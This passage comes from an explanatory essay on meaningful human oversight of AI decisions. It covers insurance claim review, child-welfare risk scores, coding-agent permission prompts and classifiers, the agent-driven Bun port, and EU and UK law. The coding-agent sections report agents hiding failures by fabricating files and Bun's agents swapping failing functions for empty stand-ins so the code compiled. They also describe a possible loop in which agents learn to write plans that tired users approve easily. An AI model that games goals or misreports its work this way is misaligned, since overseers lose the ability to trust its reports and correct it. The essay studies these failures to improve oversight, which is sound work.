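She might lack only causal power. She reads page nine, concludes that the insurer should pay and clicks "disagree", but the software sends the denial anyway and saves her answer for a quarterly report. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. If she could stop the denial by filling in a long form, she would have causal power, however much she disliked the form. Lacking a real choice may also affect how people see their own part in the outcome. In an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't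 blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

If she lacks only epistemic access, she can stop the denial with one click, but the software's summary leaves out the husband's illness and she can't open the file. She needs to know about the illness, though not everything about the claim.

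Self-control can also be the only condition that fails. The nurse reads page nine at the end of a double shift and decides to stop the denial, but she falls asleep at her desk and the letter goes out at midnight. More often, dull work makes her attention wander. Sterz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control if a normal person couldn't help it. She may then never take in page nine, which means she loses epistemic access as well.

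Finally, she might know about the husband, be wide awake and have the power to stop the letter, but let it through because her bonus depends on how many claims she finishes. Her intentions don't fit her role. The insurer may have caused this by giving her two conflicting jobs, clearing claims and catching errors.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they think the other conditions already cover it. A competent nurse knows what to do and can do it, so she is more likely to have epistemic access and to use her power well.

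Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee judgment. A guard who stops a factory robot whenever a red light comes on can meet them and prevent many injuries, but whoever decided when the light should come on did the judging. When the nurse does have to judge, most of the difficulty falls under epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer may need to know which effects of stepping in would be most desirable, and someone who knew that about the hip claim would already have judged it. The four conditions can help the insurer find out why a reviewer is failing, but it also has to know what would help her reach a good conclusion. Child-protection hotlines provide some of the best evidence on this.

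### The Allegheny hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Statistical models calculated the score from public records on the family, such as those on earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. The models estimated how likely the county was to later remove a child from the home and how likely someone was to report the family again. If the removal score was at least 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

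The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the models' inputs. Most of the scores workers saw were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases that the law required the county to investigate and cases already under investigation.

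The workers did use the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after workers had the scores, but it chose different ones. Among reports that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, the share it investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But workers followed the scores less often when the scores were wrong.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
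|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | About 30% |

Families whose true scores should have triggered the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The additional investigations also seem to have been well chosen. Among the families it investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

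The workers were better at finding children whom the tool had overlooked than at sparing families a needless visit. When a family's score was too high, they didn't clearly investigate less often than when the same score was correct, except among the highest scores.

Several conditions for judgment were present. Workers heard the call, which the models didn't use, and had the time and access to look up the family's records in the original system, where the values were correct. They had all learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. They could depart from the score, though for some cases they had to persuade a supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these conditions from their analysis and from talking to county staff. The tool didn't explain its scores, and the researchers think this could have helped or hurt. Seeing the inputs might have led workers to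 discover the fault, or persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

The study doesn't show that workers recognised the wrong scores. Suppose a worker reads the records as she always has, then gives the score some weight. If the fault has turned a long family history into zeros, the score will be too low, but she will see the history and lean towards investigating. She will follow wrong scores less often than right ones without suspecting any of them. The child benefits either way, but the lesson for the insurer is different, because on this explanation workers were good at forming their own view of a family and may have been no good at inspecting a score for errors.

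The study was also retrospective. Nobody assigned the faulty scores at random or varied the workers' access to records, so we can't tell which of the conditions mattered. It compares decisions with a corrected score and with the county's later decision to offer services, and neither directly measures harm to a child. We also can't infer from it how workers would do if they had never done the job without the scores. Workers could find the correct facts in a few clicks, so this fault was easier to catch than one in which a model weights correct facts wrongly.

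*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) adds that the Allegheny tool's decisions alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers' decisions did.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. For a random set of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation, which someone read aloud at the meeting. Workers didn't have to consult or follow the score, and each team talked until it agreed.

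Children in households with an available score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated the same share of families. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$). Workers didn't just investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through old records and paid more attention to information the model lacked, such as recent changes at home. They may also have improved on the model's risk prediction by considering whether a visit would help, since a child at high risk might gain little from another visit, while a visit to a child at lower risk might prevent an injury.

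Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The estimate is indirect because letting the tool decide was neither legal nor practical. The trial is stronger evidence than the Allegheny study that people can use such a score well. But it randomised only access to the score. Every team had discretion, additional information and a group discussion, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

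### What a reviewer needs and what only helps

These cases, together with the earlier experiments, help to separate what the nurse must have from what merely makes good judgment more likely.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An error she can detect in time | Needed | If no document or person she can reach mentions the husband's illness, care won't reveal it |
| Competence in the task | Needed | She has to see why his illness matters to a woman with a broken hip |
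| Enough time | Needed | Nobody takes in a ten-minute file in one minute |
| Authority to refuse | Needed | Without it, she can judge the claim but can't affect it |
| Information the AI lacks | Helps a great deal | She might also weigh the same file better |
| Knowledge of how the AI fails | Helps | Allegheny's workers seem to have done well without knowing about the fault |
| No penalty for refusing | Helps | Allegheny's workers resisted "mandatory" labels although they had to get approval |
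| Feedback on past decisions | Helps | She could judge well on her first day |

Gaube and colleagues likewise say that successful error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can find them, and whether the available interventions work.

When the AI is stronger than the person, the person nearly always needs information the AI lacks, because it is hard to improve on the AI by rereading the same material. The hotline workers, for example, had information from the call. If the insurer can give the nurse only one thing besides the file, it should probably be permission to phone people for more information.

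Small penalties for rejecting an output can add up until a person's authority is only formal. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can either help or hurt oversight. Someone who expects to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but someone who has to file a report after every override may accept an output she knows is wrong. The insurer could ask for a one-line reason whether she accepts or overrides the output. That would remove the incentive to agree, but it would take some of her time on every claim.

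Feedback matters more over time. A nurse who never learns what happened to her patients can't tell whether her overrides help, and after a few years her confidence may have little to do with her accuracy. When a claim is denied, the insurer may have to telephone the family to learn what happened to the patient.

### Answering first, and being made to wait

One way to protect the nurse's judgment is to hide the recommendation until she has written down her own answer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments from 2019 and 2021, the later by Buçinca and colleagues, as evidence that prompting people in this way can improve the decisions they make with algorithms. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think when they might otherwise accept an answer. Another version makes people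 spend time considering the case before they can decide. According to Sterz and colleagues, a forced pause seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, but people are less willing to accept a system that imposes one.

Later evidence suggests that neither device is enough. Clinicians gave their own answer first in all seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, but in four they still ended up less accurate than the AI alone. Answering first gives the nurse an independent opinion, but she must then decide whether to keep it. The study by Recchia and colleagues showed that more time to think doesn't necessarily help her decide.

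Answering first also saves no time. A pause takes less time, but the insurer can't ensure that she spends it thinking about the claim. It could ask her to answer first on a random tenth of claims. This would preserve some practice and take a tenth as much time, but it would do little for the other claims.

### Planted errors

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during their training became better at identifying them later. But a trial of AI-trained physicians by Qazi and colleagues showed that training has limits.

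The insurer could also plant wrong recommendations in the nurse's daily work, so that errors are no longer rare. The miss rates from the experiment on searching pictures for tools give a rough estimate of the benefit. If the model is wrong on 10 of 1,000 claims, the nurse would catch 7 of the errors. If the insurer adds 100 files with planted errors, a tenth of the 1,100 files would contain an error. The experiment's miss rate was lower at that share, and at that rate she would catch 8.4 of the 10 real errors.

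At 4.2 minutes a file, reviewing the planted claims takes seven hours, or five hours for each additional real error she catches. Ordinary review of the 1,000 claims takes 70 hours and catches 7 errors, or ten hours for each. Planting errors could therefore be a good use of her time if people read claims the way they search pictures, but nobody should assume that they do.

Planting errors has other drawbacks. More errors should make the nurse more suspicious, so she may also overturn more correct recommendations. The insurer must make sure that no planted denial reaches a patient. And it can only plant errors it has thought of. If these are all wrong dates and mismatched codes, she may get very good at finding those and still not turn to page nine.

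### Workload, rotation and practice

Limiting workload is the simplest remedy and often the most expensive. If a claim takes ten minutes to read, reviewers with a combined 840 minutes a day can read 84. An insurer with 1,000 claims a day must hire many more reviewers or admit that the AI is deciding most claims. Limiting workload also can't correct mistakes in how people weigh an AI's advice, which was the radiologists' problem in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

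Rotating the nurse between short spells of checking and other work could limit the decline in attention that Mackworth found. The insurer would then need more people who can do each job, and someone who leaves a claim half-read may have to start it again. The right length of a spell for insurance files is unknown, because reading a file keeps a person much busier than watching a dial.

If some of the other work consists of deciding claims without the model, rotation also gives her practice. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills and the Allegheny workers' earlier experience without scores both support this. But the colonoscopy studies didn't test practice as a remedy, so any figure for how much she needs would be a guess. Practice on live claims can harm patients. If she is right on 70 per cent of claims alone and 80 per cent with the model, she makes ten more wrong decisions in every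 100 practice claims. Practising on closed claims avoids that harm and takes only her time, and it also gives her feedback when the outcome is known.

### Designing the job

Reviewers may not know what checking should involve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with twelve people who had experience grading students' work in psychology or computer science. OpenAI's o4-mini had already graded 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to oversee its grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

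Most participants started grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but fell back into old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Some preferred to focus on answers where the AI might have failed a student unfairly, and one who did this had a better experience than the rest of the group.

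The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Their designs sorted answers to bring up borderline and unusual ones, and showed how confident the AI was. Some participants removed the button for accepting each grade, because it tempted them to regrade everything. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and produced twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, feedback and a clear role.

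Many of the points involve trade-offs. Reminding the nurse of the patients behind the files could make her work more meaningful, but also more distressing if she has no time to help them. A friendly AI character could make the job less lonely, but it could make the AI's mistakes harder to challenge. The workshops collected what people wanted but didn't test whether the designs would help them find more errors.

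How the insurer sorts claims affects whether the nurse reviews the hip claim. If she sees the model's least confident recommendations first, she may never reach this one, because the model is confident about it. If the insurer sorts by how much a wrong denial would hurt the patient, as some participants did with students close to failing, the claim of a 74-year-old with a new hip fracture would be near the top.

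### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green would say that even with all these remedies, the insurer is asking people to do something they mostly can't. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which restrict fully automated decisions, insist on human discretion or require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. People can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make things worse when they overrule it. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

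He also argues that these policies do harm by making flawed tools look safe. An agency can praise its algorithm as better than people and, when critics object, reply that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective could have been more careful, but the department had chosen a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

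The two child-protection studies partly counter Green's argument. He mentions that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors, so he isn't claiming that oversight never works. Some overrides that look like mistakes may also reflect aims that the algorithm ignores. The Colorado teams did well partly because they didn't treat the highest risk as the only reason to investigate. That defence is much less convincing for the judges who treated defendants with the same score unequally. Green seems right about policies that require a person but don't specify her time, information or authority, and too pessimistic about workflows that provide them.

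Green's argument about blame is harder to answer, because it would apply even if review worked well. The detective's skill has no bearing on whether the department should have bought the system. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it, with evidence that the oversight works, and get public approval before using either. If the insurer followed a similar rule, its managers would have to show that the nurse could catch errors before relying on her judgment. When she missed one, they couldn't simply point to her signature. Green also says that if an agency trusts an algorithm only if people frequently override it, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

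### Does proper review use up the time saved?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise a different objection to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be given almost any task through written instructions. Their paper is about policing. It makes an argument without new data and has not yet been peer reviewed.

They think human review can work for a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, because an officer can judge whether the score makes sense given other things she knows, without redoing the calculation. But a general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the officer's analysis for her. To find an error in the summary, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, which makes the summary redundant. If she doesn't check it that way, she isn't really overseeing it. So the more time an organisation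 saves by using the model, the less proper review it gets.

The argument is strongest for omissions. If a summary of the hip claim leaves out the husband's pneumonia, nothing in the summary looks wrong, so the nurse can find the omission only by reading the file. The workshop participants who regraded every answer had much the same problem.

But checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. If the model states that the husband is in hospital and points to page nine, the nurse can confirm this in seconds, though it might have taken her ten minutes to find. She can also notice some errors without doing the whole analysis, such as a discharge date before the operation. Suppose it takes $d$ minutes to handle a claim without AI and $v$ minutes to check the AI's work, and she checks a share $s$ of claims. The time saved per claim is

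$$d - s\,v.$$

Relins and Birks are right that if $v = d$ and she checks everything, the insurer saves no time. If $d$ is ten minutes and $v$ is four, it saves six minutes a claim even if she checks every one. But four minutes may be enough only to check what the model wrote, not to find what it left out. Auditing a random sample would show how often she misses an omission, but it wouldn't catch most of them.

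Organisations can also use AI for reasons other than saving time. An insurer could have the nurse read each file as before and then ask a model what she has missed. This would take longer than using no AI, but her review would be just as thorough. The objection therefore applies to organisations that promise both large savings and full review, as many public bodies do when they justify these tools.

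Relins and Birks recommend using a narrow tool wherever someone can build one that works. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until tests can show how it behaves on particular policing tasks. People working with a narrow tool still need the right information, since the Allegheny score was narrow and went wrong for more than a year without anyone fixing it.

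### When to leave out the AI or the reviewer

Sometimes no reviewer can make an AI safe to use. The insurer shouldn't automate the decision if the AI's errors would do serious and irreversible harm, nobody can detect them in time, and there is no good evidence that the AI performs well without help. A nurse added as a reviewer could be blamed for the errors but couldn't catch them in time. The same applies to a summary that everyone later in the workflow will rely on without opening the original. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like a minor convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

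In other cases the AI should work without a reviewer. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $r$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right recommendations that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose a reviewer overturns 2 per cent of the model's right answers. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, she has to correct more than 38 per cent of its errors to reduce the total number of errors, which is possible if she has time. If the model is wrong on only 0.5 per cent, she will do more harm than good even if she catches every error, because in 1,000 claims she removes at most 5 errors and adds about 20.

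This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they usually aren't. When the nurse reviews denials, an error she corrects might have left a patient without care, while one she introduces wastes money. If the first does ten times as much harm as the second, she needs to catch only about 40 per cent of the errors, even with the better model. When she reviews payments, the errors she introduces do more harm than the ones she corrects, so the insurer may do better to let the payments go out unreviewed and have her telephone hospital wards about the denials.

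## What changes when the AI carries out long tasks by itself?

In most of the workflows described so far, the AI made a recommendation on one case, and a person could compare it with the case file. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as programs that read files or run commands. Someone gives it a goal, and it chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses another, until it finishes or gets stuck. Much of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming.

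### One task from request to release

Suppose that, because of the hip claim, the insurer wants its claims software to stop counting a relative in hospital as an able adult at home. A developer gives the job to an agent. She can use her judgment at six points.

| Point | What the developer sees | What she can still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The problem, with no code yet | What the software should do, and why |
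| Plan | A short list of proposed steps | Whether this approach would solve the problem |
| Permission prompts | One command or file change at a time | Whether that action is safe |
| Tests | A list of passes and failures | Whether the tests check the right things |
| Final review | The new code and the agent's description of it | Whether the change is correct |
| Release | How the software behaves on real claims | Whether to keep it, change it or withdraw it |

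The agent plans to look for the relative's hospital stay in the insurer's own records. That works only if the insurer also covers him. The developer could notice this when she reads the plan. The permission prompts would only let her approve or refuse individual file edits and commands, each of them harmless. If the agent invents test patients whose husbands all have policies with the insurer, the tests will pass. In the final review, she would have to spot the problem in a database query.

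People seem to keep more control of the early decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and Claude responded to each with around ten actions and 2,400 words. Sessions in which users seemed to know their subject ended in verifiable success about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for novices. However, an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so part of the link between them may come from how the model rated them.

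### Many small approvals

An agent that asks permission for every command keeps the developer involved, but the developer then makes dozens of small decisions instead of one large one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the commands may have been fine.

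In a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, an automated check that blocks risky commands. It stopped 89.0 per cent of the same commands and let through 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6 per cent, before counting any safe commands that people refused by mistake.

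Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The experiment also measured only whether people recognise a dangerous command, which is much narrower than judging whether the agent is solving the right problem. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

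Users also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing earlier Anthropic research, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to the news site Blockchain News. They seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but more interruptions don't show that they are more alert, because someone who has turned off the approval prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop a step.

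### The agent's account of its own work

A developer who stops following each step depends on what the agent tells her afterwards. In the insurer's case, it might report that relatives in hospital no longer count as able adults and that all tests pass. She would have no reason to ask about husbands with a different insurer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files. Even when an agent hides nothing, a summary of its work can leave out what matters.

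Liu argues that organisations should specify what evidence and uncertainty must accompany an agent's output. If the agent had to name in its report the records it searched, the developer could see that they covered only the insurer's own customers, but she would still have to know why that mattered.

### More changes than people can read

Even a good summary takes time to check, and agents write code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

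By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. About 90 per cent of them carried the company's label for AI-written work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them increased by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. There were now 310 for each of those 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. People still did more reviewing than before, commenting on about 65 of the 310, compared with 39 of the original 100.

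The overall share of pull requests that got a human review fell. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. But a comparison within a month can't detect a decline that affects all pull requests. AI reviewers may have made up for the decline in human review, though the study didn't test how good they were.

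Review may also have decreased without causing harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. Much of the earlier review may have been routine approval of changes that were fine.

Or the harm may not have appeared in these measures yet. Reviewers help decide what merges, so the merge rate is a poor measure of quality if they have become more lenient. He and colleagues had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the total, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

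The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and its results make it hard to believe that human review kept up. It doesn't show whether the thinner review was harmless. The company could find out more by having people fully review a random sample of AI-written changes, then comparing the faults that turn up in that sample with those in the rest over the next year or two.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

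Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about unused skills to agents, and say that overseeing agents makes people lose the attention and knowledge they need to do it.

They also describe a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well. If the agent's developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to produce plans that are easy to approve. The user then has even less reason to look closely.

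This is a position paper and reports no experiment. The research it cites documents inattention among people who use agents, and loss of skill with other kinds of automation. The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill is an inference from these two findings. The testers in Anthropic's study got worse within a session, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential", and they have evidence for only some of its steps. For example, people prefer and trust models that agree with them, but the paper doesn't show that careless approvals have changed how any agent behaves.

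Their remedies could still help even if the damage isn't lasting, and the figures from Claude Code offer a rough test of several:

- **Breaks and rotation.** These might prevent the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. But even early in a session the testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so rest alone wouldn't make them good at the job.
- **Reviewing work in batches.** People reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they think harder about larger units. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, and Anthropic didn't test whether they would catch a bad one.
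- **Automated checks before human review.** The classifier's results support this, at least for commands that are clearly dangerous.
- **Monitoring the overseer.** A manager could watch whether a developer rejects less over time, but that would also happen if the agent improved. Planted errors can separate the two explanations. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance.

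They also want organisations to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target, and its count of merged pull requests didn't reflect the decline in review. He and colleagues suggest also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review.

### The Bun port

Developers could also accept that they will never read most of what agents write, and use their judgment earlier, by deciding what the result must do (the specification), which tests it must pass and what the agent may not touch. This would put them over the loop, like the insurer's policy team.

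*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used agents to port it to Rust, which automatically rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. He ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. The change added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read it.

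1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents drafted a second document on how long the program needs each piece of data in memory. Other agents reviewed both, and Sumner read over them.
2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections.
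4. Agents then worked through about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, which means turning into a program that can run. After that they fixed the failing tests.
5. Once every test passed, Sumner checked that the tests had really run, tried some commands himself and merged the code. He didn't yet feel confident enough to release it as a finished version.

Some of this clearly took judgment. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. That met the goal as he had worded it but defeated its purpose. He noticed, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. Agents had also run commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. For tests that could overload the machine, he decided that asking the agents to be careful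 was not enough, and had the operating system enforce the limits.

So Sumner exercised some of his judgment earlier, but he still exercised plenty of it later. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, read a lot of the new code beside the old, and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that had caused the fault instead of repairing the code by hand.

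Bun was an unusually good candidate. The old program specified almost everything the new one should do, and its existing tests made more than a million checks on each of three platforms. A company that wants something new has to write its own specification and tests, which is much of the difficulty. The account also comes from Sumner himself, who works for Anthropic, the company that owns Bun and sells the agent. In July, Willison (2026) found signs that his copy of Claude Code was already running on the port, which is some outside confirmation that it works.

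### Reviewers that share the agent's errors

The agents that reviewed Bun's code used the same model as the agents that wrote it. The reviewers worked separately, saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught bugs in code that had compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. An AI reviewer can therefore catch its own model's mistakes, at least when it has a different task and doesn't see the writer's reasoning.

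But such reviewers are likely to miss some of the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. The overlap was 20.9 per cent between AI reviewers, 3.4 per cent between people, and 5.1 per cent between an AI and a person. Most of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. If code review is similar, an AI reviewer adds more to a person's review than to another AI's.

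Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults, and half of those are faults that no copy of the model can detect. At least 10 per cent of faults will then get through, however many copies the company runs. Liu likewise expects extra agents to help when they draw on independent models, tools or evidence. Bun's compiler and existing tests were useful because they could reject code that every copy of the model would accept.

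### When the specification is wrong

After all the tests had passed, Bun's developers found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and failed in the new one. In one case, an agent had used a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048, and had noted in a comment that a later step would supply the real value. That step never happened, and some real projects exceeded the new version's limit on file names. The lower limit also exposed a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The reviewing agents had to check that the new code behaved like the old, and by that standard copying the mistake was correct.

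The insurer could have the same problem even if the agent made no mistakes. Suppose the agent finds every relative who is in hospital, whichever company insures them, and the software stops counting them as able adults. When the husband goes home on day five, still weak, the software counts him as able again. The tests pass because they are based on the same request, and the AI reviewers confirm that the code does what the developer asked. More reviewers won't help unless one of them considers what the rule is for. An AI reviewer might do so if given some real claims and the reason for the change as well as the code.

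The developer can't count on anticipating every such case, just as the policy team couldn't write a rule for every household. She can release the change for a small number of claims first and ask a nurse to read those in which a relative has recently been in hospital. The nurse wouldn't need to understand the code to see that a man who has just had pneumonia can't lift his wife out of a chair.

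## What does the law count as human judgment?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and some American states have rules that depend on whether a person took part in a decision, so legislators have had to define taking part. To compare their definitions, suppose the insurer's physician signs 400 denials a day, all recommended by the model. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each, 60 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each PxDx denial. But if a file takes ten minutes to read, she would need almost 67 hours to read all 400. She can open any file and decline to sign any denial, and she declines a few every week.

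### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, and a private insurer would usually need explicit consent.

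European data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let the insurer avoid Article 22 by having anyone click a button. Dutch guidance from 2025 also calls for meaningful involvement, according to the privacy-software company Sourcepoint. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but keeping the word "solely".

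The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

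Under the ruling, whoever settles the outcome in practice makes the decision, even if someone else formally makes it later. If the insurer buys its recommendations from another company, that company might be making the decisions. It is less clear what the ruling means for a model the insurer runs itself.

"Draws strongly" and meaningful review are also different tests. A physician who reads each file for ten minutes and nearly always agrees with a very good model would have much the same rate of agreement as a lender who follows a score automatically. A court would need to know what the physician did with the files as well as how often she agreed.

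The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means automatically evaluating things like a person's health or finances. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The UK regulator's guidance on AI, written before the Act, says that reviewers should weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and not just apply the recommendation routinely. The Act made it easier for organisations to automate many decisions but kept stricter limits on those that use health data.

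### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable her to "remain aware" of "automation bias". Awareness may not be enough, since bad advice influenced even trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

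The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a second check adds little if both people make the same errors.

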